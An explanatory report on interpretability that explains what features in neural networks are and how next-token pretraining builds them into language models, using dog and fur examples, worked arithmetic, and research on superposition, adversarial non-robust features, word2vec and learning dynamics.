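# Features in neural networks: what they are and how pretraining builds them into language models

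## The concept of a dog inside a language model: the background

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network has learned to represent, such as that a sentence is about a dog or that the thing being discussed has fur. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. No one gives it a list of concepts, but researchers find traces of a great many concepts in the numbers it computes. They still disagree about the exact definition of "feature", but this loose one is enough for following one word through a model.

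People who know what a dog is know that it is an animal, has fur and four legs, barks, and is kept as a pet. Psychologists collect this knowledge by asking people for it. In *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, Antal and de Almeida (2026) showed 100 people drawings of 260 everyday objects and asked them to name each object, put it in a category and list three features, for a total of 78,000 features. They note that bark, fur, tail and animal are typical of the features that define DOG in the literature. Some properties group things together, such as wings, which birds in general have. Others tell things apart, such as an udder, which belongs more or less only to the cow. Fur groups the dog with cats and bears, while barking distinguishes it from them.

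Psychologists usually don't count "is an animal" as a true semantic feature of a dog, so Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013), in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*, removed such category entries before computing their results. Work on language models counts "animal" as a feature just as it does "furry". *The semantic richness of abstract concepts* cautions that property lists reflect regularities in how people describe a concept and are not a verbatim readout of what is in their heads. Similarly, a list of dog properties gives researchers something to look for in a language model but doesn't guarantee that the model divides up the concept of a dog the same way.

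### From the word to the prediction

Most current language models are transformers, a type of network that works on tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model receives each one as its entry number in a fixed vocabulary. The unfinished sentence "The dog wagged its" therefore reaches the model as a list of numbers. These numbers don't reflect meaning, so the number for "dog" has no more in common with the number for "puppy" than with the number for "mortgage".

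The model first replaces each token's entry number with a vector, an ordered list of numbers called the token's embedding. A learned matrix holds one embedding for every token in the vocabulary, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes in its summary of the architecture. "Dog" has the same embedding whether the text is about a spaniel or a hot dog, so any difference in how the model represents the word must come from later steps.

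From here on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, but every layer of the model reads from it and adds its result back in. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update at layer $\ell$ as

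$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after that layer and the two other terms are what the layer's two parts contribute. The numbers that the network computes at some layer for a given input are its activation there. Nothing overwrites the stream. What one layer has added stays until another layer adds something that cancels it.

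Elhage and colleagues report that these vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. They also report that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position.

Attention comes first in each layer and moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, combines information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the current position's vector. In "hot dog", a head can move information from "hot" to the position of "dog", shifting the vector there away from animals and towards food. Positions can't draw on later ones, so in "The dog wagged its", only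 the vector at "its" can draw on the whole phrase.

The feed-forward part consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. A neuron takes in many numbers and outputs one. In an example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), a neuron with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 receives the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplies each input by its weight and adds up the products.

$$0.34 \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.02 \times 0.4 \;+\; 1.01 \times 0.6 = 0.666$$

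A rule then sets any negative total to zero and leaves positive totals unchanged, so the neuron's activation is 0.666. Other networks use similar but smoother rules. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "its" to predict the next token. Another learned matrix, the unembedding, holds one list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. To score "tail", the model multiplies each number in the final vector by the matching weight in the list for "tail" and adds up the products, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. A function called softmax then converts the scores for all tokens into probabilities that sum to one.

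Elhage and colleagues analyse a transformer with no layers, which only embeds and unembeds tokens. At best, it reproduces the statistics of word pairs, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". At the position of "its", such a model can use only the word "its" to predict the next word, and many nouns fit. To favour "tail", a transformer has to bring information from "dog" and "wagged" to that position, so the vectors at those two words have to contain that information.

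### Pretraining

The weights start as small random numbers, so the model at first predicts nonsense. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts them by having the model predict the next token over a very large body of text. The aim is a good estimate of how probable any stretch of text is. For example, the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that "dog bites man" is much more frequent than "man bites dog".

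The measure of failure is the cross-entropy loss. For each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and training lowers the average over all positions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

Suppose the text continues "The dog wagged its tail". If a model gives "tail" a probability of 0.02, its loss at this position is 3.91 (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.22.

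Gradient descent computes, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped introduce the procedure for networks with several layers, gave its simplest version in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) as $\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \partial E/\partial w$. The change in a weight is proportional to the slope of the error $E$ with respect to that weight, and $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. Hinton used squared error rather than cross-entropy, but the principle is the same. Training a language model repeats this step over many batches of text.

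Nobody labels dogs or fur during pretraining. The correct answer at each position is the next token, which the text already contains. So if a model ends up with something that represents "furry", that is because the weights that produce it improve the model's predictions.

Completing "The dog wagged its" is weak evidence that a language model knows anything about dogs, because "wagged its" is nearly enough to predict the next word and the model could have memorised the phrase. Completing a variety of sentences is stronger evidence. "The dog left its ... all over the sofa" calls for "fur" or "hair", and "Someone knocked, and the dog began to ..." calls for "bark". *A Structured Language Model*, an early paper on using grammar for prediction, gives the example "the dog I heard yesterday barked again", where a model that looks only at the preceding three words can't use "dog" to predict "barked".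 The same continuations turn up with "spaniel", "puppy" and "our old terrier". Memorising every combination would take a great deal of capacity. Computing one property and using it in all of them takes less, and much of what holds for dogs as animals also helps with cats and cows.

Hinton demonstrated the effect in a small network. He took two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same structure, and wrote them out as 104 facts of the form "Victoria has-husband James". The network had to supply the last name. Each person had a separate input unit, so no two people were more alike in the input than any other two (token numbers have the same property). These input units fed into a group of only six units. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the facts, one of the six mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded the generation, with an intermediate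 value for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The input contained none of these properties. Hinton tested the network on the remaining four facts, and it completed all four correctly in one run and three in another.

None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton's explanation is that the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer ("aunt" can only be a woman), so the sex of the person in the question was redundant. On this account, a network learns a feature that is true of the world only if it improves the predictions. Two runs on 104 tidy facts can't establish that for a model trained on a large part of the internet, but they make it reasonable to expect.

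### Reading a feature from an activation

Suppose that a model represents the features "animal", "furry" and "barks". One common proposal is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, and that how far an activation extends in that direction measures how strongly the feature is present.

Let the three directions be perpendicular and of length one: "animal" is (1, 0, 0), "furry" is (0, 1, 0) and "barks" is (0, 0, 1). The activation for "dog" is (2, 1.5, 1). Reading a feature means multiplying the activation and the feature's direction number by number and adding the products, which is called taking the dot product. For "animal" this gives 2×1 + 1.5×0 + 1×0 = 2. For "furry" it gives 1.5, and for "barks" it gives 1.

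With these directions the dot product only picks out one number from the list, and one could have read the strengths off by eye. Real models offer no such convenience. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason for its features to line up with the individual coordinates. Rotate the first two directions, then, and let "animal" be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "furry" (−0.8, 0.6, 0), while "barks" stays put. These are still perpendicular and of length one. A dog with the same strengths as before now has the activation

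$$2\,(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0) + 1.5\,(-0.8,\ 0.6,\ 0) + 1\,(0,\ 0,\ 1) = (0,\ 2.5,\ 1)$$

The first coordinate is zero and the second is 2.5, and neither has a particular meaning. The dot product with "animal" is still 0×0.6 + 2.5×0.8 + 1×0 = 2, and with "furry" it is still 1.5. Anyone who knows a feature's direction can therefore recover its strength, which isn't visible in the individual coordinates.

The readings are exact only because the directions are at right angles. If "animal" and "furry" had a dot product of 0.1, the reading for "animal" would be 2 + 1.5×0.1 = 2.15, because it would include part of the "furry" component. Researchers use the term superposition for a model representing more features than it has dimensions, which makes some of this interference unavoidable.

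The model itself also computes dot products. A neuron's weighted sum is the dot product of its input with its weights, and the score for "tail" is the dot product of the final vector with the weights for "tail". If the model represents "furry" as a direction, later layers and the output step can detect it with a single dot product.

### One neuron per concept, or many

In the rotated example, "animal" is spread over two coordinates, both of which also help represent "furry". In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted local representations, which use one unit for each thing, with distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many things. They granted that the local scheme is easier to understand and build. But a network of 100 neurons with one concept per neuron can represent only 100 concepts, while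 the same network has 4,950 pairs of neurons and far more groups of ten.

Hinton and colleagues were more interested in generalisation. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. In a distributed network this happens automatically, because the patterns for the two apes overlap, and changing the connections leading out of one pattern changes the effects of the other. If it later turns out that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, further changes confine the fact to the part of the pattern that is unique to chimpanzees. Hinton and colleagues add that one part of a pattern might be common to all apes and another, overlapping part to all pets, so that a thing can belong to several types at once. This is roughly the case for a dog, which is an animal, a pet and something with fur. They also acknowledge that overlap causes harmful interference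 when two things are unrelated and the network only has to remember them.

In 1986 the researchers could design such patterns by hand or watch six units at a time. Today's language models have thousands of dimensions at each position, with no list of what each one represents.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have several ways to study whether a trained model contains anything like "furry", and they support different conclusions. Theoretical work derives what training on prediction should produce, under assumptions that real text and real models only partly meet. In toy networks, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can check exactly how a network stores them. Training a model on data of known composition lets them link a feature to what the text contained. Probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, can show that a property is readable from those activations,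 but the model may not use it. Recordings of single neurons test whether one neuron is enough to represent a concept. Sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into a few entries from a large learned dictionary, can find features that nobody thought to look for, but researchers then have to work out what the entries mean. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers intervene by strengthening or removing it and checking whether the output changes. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during pretraining, show when a feature appears and sometimes what was there before it.

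## What counts as a feature: the definitions compared

When researchers look for a "furry" feature in a language model, some use "feature" to mean the furriness itself, a property of whatever the text is about, while others mean the pattern of numbers in the model that responds to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that papers use words such as "feature" and "circuit" for different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare.

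### Features, concepts, categories and columns

In much of machine learning, a feature is a column of input data. A table of dogs might have columns for weight, age and coat length, which someone chose before training began. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, similarly uses "input features" for the pixels or tokens that a network receives. A language model receives only tokens, with no column for fur, so it has to work out from them that an animal is furry.

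A category is a group of things, such as dogs or mammals. Belonging to a category is a property, so "is a dog" can be a feature. But many features don't correspond to a natural category. For example, furriness comes in degrees, and being inside a quotation is a property of a position in a text.

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts, giving "a dog" as an example. A concept differs from a word because a word like "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, while the concept of a financial institution stays the same wherever it comes up. A concept also differs from a feature. People had the concept of an udder long before language models existed, but a model has no feature for it if nothing inside the model responds to udders.

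### Definitions that start from the input

The most familiar definition of a feature is a property of the input that people can understand. "Is about a dog" and "has fur" both qualify, as would nearly everything on the psychologists' lists. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found this definition too narrow. AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, could discover an important chemical structure that people didn't yet understand, and it would be odd to say that the program had no feature for it.

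Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature much more broadly, as any function that takes an input and returns a number. Their example is a function that measures how "furry" an image is. A function that returns 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else also qualifies, as does one that combines unrelated things, such as returning 1 for dogs and mortgages. Elhage and colleagues object that "cat" and "car" look like features, whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures of features. They also point out that the same features form reliably in different networks, which is not true of arbitrary functions. The breadth is less of a problem for Ilyas and colleagues because they then sort the functions by how well they predict the correct answer.

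Researchers in causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, assume that true underlying factors produced the data and study whether a learner can recover them. A dog's fur would be one of those factors even if no network ever learned to represent it. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with research on language models, where calling something a feature usually implies no claim about how the data was produced.

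Elhage and colleagues provisionally settled on defining a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. Good image models consistently develop neurons that detect curves, so a curve is a feature. One would expect a network with too few neurons to have some that respond to both cats and cars, and a larger network would presumably separate the two. The definition does not depend on human understanding, so it can also cover the chemical properties AlphaFold represents.

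This definition is hard to apply to a concept such as "dog", though. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons in large language models rarely correspond to clean features, so testing whether "dog" qualifies would require a larger network that nobody has trained. "Has fur" is harder still, because a large network might have a neuron for fur, while an even larger one might have separate neurons for wet fur, fur coats and fur on the sofa, and none for fur in general. The definition therefore needs to specify how large the network must be. If it must be large enough for every feature to have a neuron, the definition relies on the concept it is supposed to explain. Elhage and colleagues concede that it is "slightly circular" and think it is important not to commit to a definition too early.

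### Definitions that start from the activations

Most work on language models looks for features inside the network. Joshi and colleagues list four things that researchers have called a feature:

- a single neuron
- a direction in activation space
- an entry in the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder
- a node in a circuit, meaning a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour

Under the four definitions, the feature "has fur" might be neuron 1,204 in layer 9, the direction (−0.8, 0.6, 0) from the earlier worked example, dictionary entry 20,417, or a component that helps turn "dog" into a prediction of "fur". One model could contain all four. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses "feature" for the units of a sparse autoencoder and leaves open how those units relate to human concepts.

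Elhage and colleagues generally think of features as directions that, scaled by their strengths, add up to the activation, as in the earlier worked example. Only the step from strengths to activation is linear. The strength of the "dog" feature may depend on the text in a complicated way, since putting "hot" before the word "dog" can change its meaning from an animal to a food.

"Dog" and "has fur" are both features under this definition if the model gives each a direction. But a space has infinitely many directions, and most don't correspond to anything meaningful, so being a direction isn't enough to make something a feature of interest. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace (a line, a plane or their equivalent in more dimensions) a feature, and leave what it represents, if anything, to experiment. By their definition, the fur direction and a randomly chosen one are both features. Barez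 and colleagues cite evidence that models represent some concepts along curved surfaces, so requiring a feature to be a direction may also be too strict.

Another idea is that features are the primitives of the network's computation, like the variables that a programmer would find after translating the network back into readable code. Suppose a network has to name four animals and gives them these activations:

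| Animal | Activation |
|---|---|
| adult dog | (1, 1) |
| puppy | (1, −1) |
| adult cat | (−1, 1) |
| kitten | (−1, −1) |

We can describe the network as having two features, species and age, with one coordinate for each, or as having four, "adult dog", "puppy", "adult cat" and "kitten", with exactly one active at a time. Both accounts reproduce every activation. The next step of the computation may not decide between them either. To score the word "puppy", the network could take the dot product of the activation with (1, −1), which gives 2 for a puppy, 0 for an adult dog or a kitten, and −2 for an adult cat. We can read this calculation as combining species with age or as detecting puppies. The accounts still differ on "dog", which is a primitive only in the first.

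Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells, and none of these levels is the single correct one. The best decomposition depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control. In the example, the two-feature account would be more attractive if many other parts of the network read the species coordinate alone, for instance to predict "barked" for dogs of any age. Calling a feature "primitive" is then a judgement about which description works best, and it is hard to base a definition on such a judgement.

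Barez and colleagues offer the most demanding definition. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence or expression of the concept and which is causally relevant to it. For "has fur", the structure has to be active when the text concerns something furry, and strengthening or weakening it has to change how the model handles the concept. A direction from which researchers can read fur doesn't qualify if the rest of the model doesn't use it. A concept can have more than one such structure. Barez and colleagues say that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be just one of several structures involved in refusal.

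A direction can meet both of these conditions and still represent a different concept. Most animals that people write about are furry, so a direction for "animal" would predict fur fairly well, and strengthening it might make the model more likely to write "fur". It could therefore be mistaken for the fur feature until someone tested it on frogs and fur coats. Joshi and colleagues similarly point out that testing whether sentiment and topic vary independently requires cases in which one changes and the other stays the same.

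### Content and vehicle

Philosophers distinguish the content of a representation, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is what carries the content. On a printed page, the content of the word "dog" is a kind of animal and the vehicle is the ink. In a language model, the content might be "is about a dog" and the vehicle might be a direction in the residual stream. Williams and colleagues observe that researchers use "feature" sometimes for the content and sometimes for the vehicle. Properties and functions of the input are contents, while neurons, directions and dictionary entries are vehicles.

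Distinguishing content from vehicle fully resolves some disagreements. For example, a model and its rotated copy behave identically. One researcher might say that they have the same features, because both respond to fur in the same way. Another might say that they don't, because the fur direction is (0, 1, 0) in one and (−0.8, 0.6, 0) in the other. Both are right, because the two models represent the same content with different vehicles.

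A harder question is what gives a vehicle its content. Suppose a direction is strongly active for dogs and somewhat active for wolves. It could be about dogs, with occasional errors, or about dog-like animals in general. Williams and colleagues list several things that could determine the content, including the vehicle's relationship to inputs, outputs, training examples and other vehicles. If the content is whatever activates the vehicle, the model can never mistake a wolf for a dog, because the wolf becomes part of the content. If the content depends on the vehicle's effects on the output, a direction that makes the model write "kennel" and "barked" may be about dogs even when a wolf activates it.

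The title of the paper by Ronge and colleagues gives a real example of this puzzle, a coffee feature that activates on coffins. We could call it a coffee feature that sometimes activates in error, or a feature for words that start with "coff". Separating content from vehicle makes the choice between these descriptions clearer but doesn't settle it.

Features can also represent different kinds of content. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher David Chalmers, who points out that talking about features in general obscures the difference between representing an object, a property and a whole proposition. For example, a model could have features for "dog" and "has fur", each of which can be true of something a text describes, without having a separate feature for the fact that dogs have fur.

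### Patterns that predict but mean nothing to people

The examples so far have been things people can name, but Ilyas and colleagues studied patterns that people can't even see. They wanted to explain adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so slightly that people don't notice, but enough that a classifier gives a different answer. For example, a classifier might label a photograph of a dog as a cat after the change, even though the photograph still looks like a dog to people. They proposed that these slight changes alter patterns that really do help to predict the label, whereas a common view had been that such errors were quirks of the network or of limited training data.

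Let $y$ be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and scale each feature $f$ so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

Say that $f$ is +1 for floppy ears and −1 for other ears, and that it agrees with the label on 90% of the images. The average is then 0.9×1 + 0.1×(−1) = 0.8. A useful feature is also robust if the correlation survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an adversary could make to each image:

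$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Tiny changes to the pixels can't turn floppy ears into pointed ones. A faint texture might also be useful, agreeing with the label on 90% of images for an average score of 0.8. But if an adversary can reverse it on every image, its worst-case average is −1, so it is non-robust.

To find out whether real images contain such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people. For each image, they picked a class at random, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class, and then used that class as the label. An obvious dog might therefore have the label "ship". They trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

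They also made a version that changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A classifier trained on it could get every training image right by learning that whatever looks like a dog is a "cat", but that rule would be wrong on almost every ordinary photograph.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
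| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed rule for new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score about 10%. The classifiers had learned something that carries over to ordinary photographs, although the visible content of their training images was useless or misleading. Gabriel Goh found that images in the random version contain a little visible evidence for their new labels, which could account for some of that version's accuracy. In the fixed-rule version, the visible evidence points to the wrong class, so it is a less likely explanation for the 43.7% accuracy.

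Ilyas and colleagues conclude that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts equally well. They also conclude that as long as a model relies on patterns people don't understand, an explanation limited to what they understand will leave out part of what the model does.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) disputes that the non-robust patterns are features. The researchers used the same procedure to produce images with only robust or only non-robust patterns, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels, and in one of these the network had to fill in hidden patches of an image, which is similar to predicting missing text. The researchers then tested how accurately a simple classifier could sort images using what each network had learned,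 and divided that accuracy by the accuracy after training on natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust patterns and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues call the non-robust patterns shortcuts specific to one way of training.

This is good evidence that those patterns are less generally useful than ears and tails, but it doesn't show that the original classifier failed to represent them. The patterns were extracted from a network trained with labels, so it isn't surprising that they help most with that kind of training. Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for one training method rarely fool networks trained by another, as one would expect if each method learned its own shortcuts. Language models may also have their own shortcuts, but neither paper tested text.

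### Should a feature have to make sense to people?

"Human-interpretable" can be read strictly or loosely. Ronge and colleagues adopt a strict test from the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben, under which a part of a model represents a human concept if it becomes active on instances of the concept and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the prediction. This test works for "dog" because people already have the concept and can supply instances. A looser test would require only that people can describe the property after seeing examples. Many properties that have no name would pass it, such as "fur on something that shouldn't have it".

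An even looser test is whether people could learn to understand the feature. Joshi and colleagues cite research in which concepts taken from the game-playing program AlphaZero improved the play of chess grandmasters. Under the strict test, those concepts became human-interpretable only once the grandmasters had studied them, even though nothing in AlphaZero had changed. The property "is about a dog or a mortgage" is easy to understand, but hardly anyone would want to count it as one feature.

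The best reason to keep the requirement is that it makes claims testable. Anyone can collect sentences about furry and hairless animals and check whether a direction separates the two groups. Knowing what to collect is much harder when nobody can describe the property. Researchers can still record which inputs activate a structure, test whether they can predict its activation on new inputs, and measure how the output changes when they suppress it. If the structure is important, they can then invent a word for it.

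Defenders could also appeal to the purpose of the research. Barez and colleagues describe the field as largely human-centred, in that it seeks explanations people can reason about. This is a sensible reason to study interpretable features first, but it has no bearing on what a network contains.

A third argument for requiring features to be easy to understand is that otherwise any function of the input would count. But requiring the network to represent and use the property already excludes most of those functions. Requiring features to be easy to understand also wouldn't exclude an arbitrary combination like "dog or mortgage", which is easy to understand.

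The case against the requirement starts with the image classifiers, which got much of their accuracy from patterns that no one would call interpretable. Text differs from images because a pixel can change by an invisible amount, while a token can only stay the same or become another token. That may rule out close equivalents of adversarial images, but text can still contain regularities that readers never notice, such as a punctuation habit that is typical of one website and helps predict what comes next on its pages.

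If only interpretable properties count as features, the claim that "language models have interpretable features" also can't be refuted by finding uninterpretable ones, because those wouldn't be features. Defenders of this definition could instead ask how much of a model's behaviour the interpretable features explain, which is a better question. But they would still need a name for the uninterpretable properties that explain the rest, and "feature" is the obvious choice.

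The requirement that features be interpretable is easy to add unintentionally, as the paper by Barez and colleagues shows. Their definition of a concept explicitly allows for concepts with no natural human description. A page later, they introduce features as representations of "a human-interpretable concept", though their formal definition doesn't repeat the restriction. Joshi and colleagues take a cleaner approach, first identifying a structure and then gathering evidence about whether it is interpretable.

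### The working definition

In the rest of this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, whether or not people understand that property. A network represents a property if something in its activations varies with the property across a wide range of inputs, and if later steps of the computation use that variation. Whatever varies in this way is the feature's carrier, which philosophers call its vehicle. The carrier may be a neuron, a direction, a curve or a more complicated structure.

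"Has fur" is a feature of a language model if the model's activations consistently distinguish spaniels and cats from frogs and snakes, and the model uses that difference, for example to predict "shed" or "fluffy". Two models can represent the same property differently, and one model can represent it in several ways. Researchers who have only read a property from the activations, or only found a dictionary entry with a plausible label, have identified a candidate feature.

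## Theory: why learning to predict text should produce features

If a network learns the features that improve its predictions, theorists should be able to work out from the statistics of text which features it will learn and how it will represent them. So far they can do this only for networks much simpler than a transformer.

### Words and their neighbours

In the 1950s, the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. "Dog" and "puppy" both appear near "leash", "vet" and "barked", whereas "mortgage" appears near "lender" and "repayments". Someone who had never seen a dog could work out from enough sentences that dogs and puppies are alike.

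The 2013 program word2vec applies this idea. It gives every word two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour. During training, it takes two words that occur close together in a text, such as "dog" and "bark", and adjusts their vectors to increase the dot product. It also pairs "dog" with $k$ words drawn at random and adjusts the vectors to decrease those dot products.

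Levy and Goldberg worked out in 2014 which dot products minimise the loss, a result that Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, take as their starting point. Let $x$ be the dot product for words $i$ and $j$, and let $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The pair contributes

$$-P(i,j)\log\sigma(x) \;-\; k\,P(i)P(j)\log\sigma(-x)$$

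to the loss, where $P(i,j)$ is how often the two words occur together and $P(i)P(j)$ is how often they would do so by chance. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$x = \log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)} - \log k$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Suppose "dog" has a probability of 0.001, "bark" has a probability of 0.0001, and the two occur together with a probability of 0.000002. If the words were independent, that last probability would be 0.0000001, so the pair is 20 times as common as chance predicts, and its PMI is the natural logarithm of 20, or 3.0. With five random words per real pair, the best dot product is 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4. A pair that occurs together exactly as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0, so its best dot product is −1.6.

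"Dog" and "puppy" have a high PMI with many of the same words, so their vectors need similar dot products with the vectors of those words. The easiest way to achieve this is to make the two vectors similar, even though the formula contains nothing about animals.

Training could reach these values exactly only if the vectors were long enough to fit every entry in the table of PMI values, and Karkada and colleagues note that in practice they never are. In their experiments, each of 10,000 words had a vector of 200 numbers, so the network had two million numbers to fit the PMI values of about 50 million word pairs. A network this small can't store each pair separately and has to use what the pairs have in common.

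### Analogies

The best-known result of word2vec is that its vectors complete analogies. If one subtracts "man" from "king" and adds "woman", the nearest vector is usually that of "queen". The earlier example with two coordinates for species and age works the same way:

$$\text{puppy} - \text{dog} + \text{cat} = (1,-1) - (1,1) + (-1,1) = (-1,-1) = \text{kitten}$$

No one trains word2vec to do this. In the experiments by Karkada and colleagues, it completed 68.0% of the analogies in a standard test.

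The logarithm in the PMI helps explain why. Suppose "playful" occurs three times as often near words for young animals as near words for adult ones, whatever the species. Going from "dog" to "puppy" then adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the PMI with "playful", and so does going from "cat" to "kitten". If the same is true of "newborn", "litter" and other words associated with youth, the two steps change the dot products in the same way, and a single direction can represent "young". If youth affected which words appear near dog words and cat words differently, the two steps would differ and the analogy would be less accurate.

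### Broad distinctions first

Levy and Goldberg's result describes the end of training. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) works out the whole course of training for a network that learns the properties of things. The network has one input unit per thing, a hidden layer and one output unit per property. It is linear, meaning that its units only compute weighted sums and no rule sets negative totals to zero.

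Suppose it has to learn this table:

| | can move | breathes | has wheels | barks | meows | carries passengers | carries cargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| truck | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network learns many cells of this table at once. Saxe and colleagues analyse the table with singular value decomposition, which splits it into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the things with a pattern over the properties, and its singular value measures how strongly the two patterns go together.

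One pattern gives +1 to the animals and −1 to the vehicles. Adding up each column with these signs gives 0 for "can move", 2 for "breathes", −2 for "has wheels", 1 each for "barks" and "meows", and −1 for each kind of load. As a vector, this list of totals has length √12, or 3.46. The pattern itself, (1, 1, −1, −1), has length 2, and the ratio of the two lengths, 1.73, is the singular value. The same calculation for dog against cat gives nonzero totals only for "barks" and "meows", and the ratio is 1.

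At the start of training the weights are small, and the strength $a$ of each mode in the network is close to zero. It then grows according to

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s-a)$$

where $s$ is the singular value and $\tau$ sets the unit of time. The factor $a$ appears on the right because two layers of weights produce the mode together, and gradient descent changes each in proportion to the other. While both are tiny, neither changes much. Growth speeds up as they get larger and stops when $a$ reaches $s$. A mode that starts at strength $a_0$ reaches half its final strength at

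$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

With $a_0 = 0.001$, the times are:

| Mode | Singular value | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| thing (all four alike) | 2.65 | 1.49 τ |
| animal against vehicle | 1.73 | 2.15 τ |
| dog against cat | 1 | 3.45 τ |
| car against truck | 1 | 3.45 τ |

The network first learns what dogs, cats, cars and trucks have in common, then how the animals differ from the vehicles, and only then how dogs differ from cats. Saxe and colleagues prove that broad distinctions have larger singular values than fine ones whenever the properties come from a branching process like evolution, in which close relatives share more properties. If the network had only one layer of weights, every mode would reach half strength at the same time, about 0.69 τ.

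Learning the modes in this order causes a temporary mistake. At 2.6 τ the network has nearly finished learning the first two modes but has hardly begun on "dog against cat". Its output is then about 0.53 for whether a dog barks and about 0.38 for whether a dog meows. It has learned that animals tend to make these noises, but not yet which animal makes which. The output for meowing later falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors with those of children, who sometimes believe that worms have bones.

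The hidden layer has one direction for each mode. When training ends, each thing's position along a direction is the square root of the mode's strength, multiplied by the thing's place in the pattern. In the order of the table, this gives (0.81, 0.66, 0.71, 0) for the dog, (0.81, 0.66, −0.71, 0) for the cat and (0.81, −0.66, 0, 0.71) for the car. The second direction represents "animal" and the third separates dogs from cats. The whole arrangement may be rotated, as in the earlier example of reading features from an activation, and then no single neuron corresponds to "animal".

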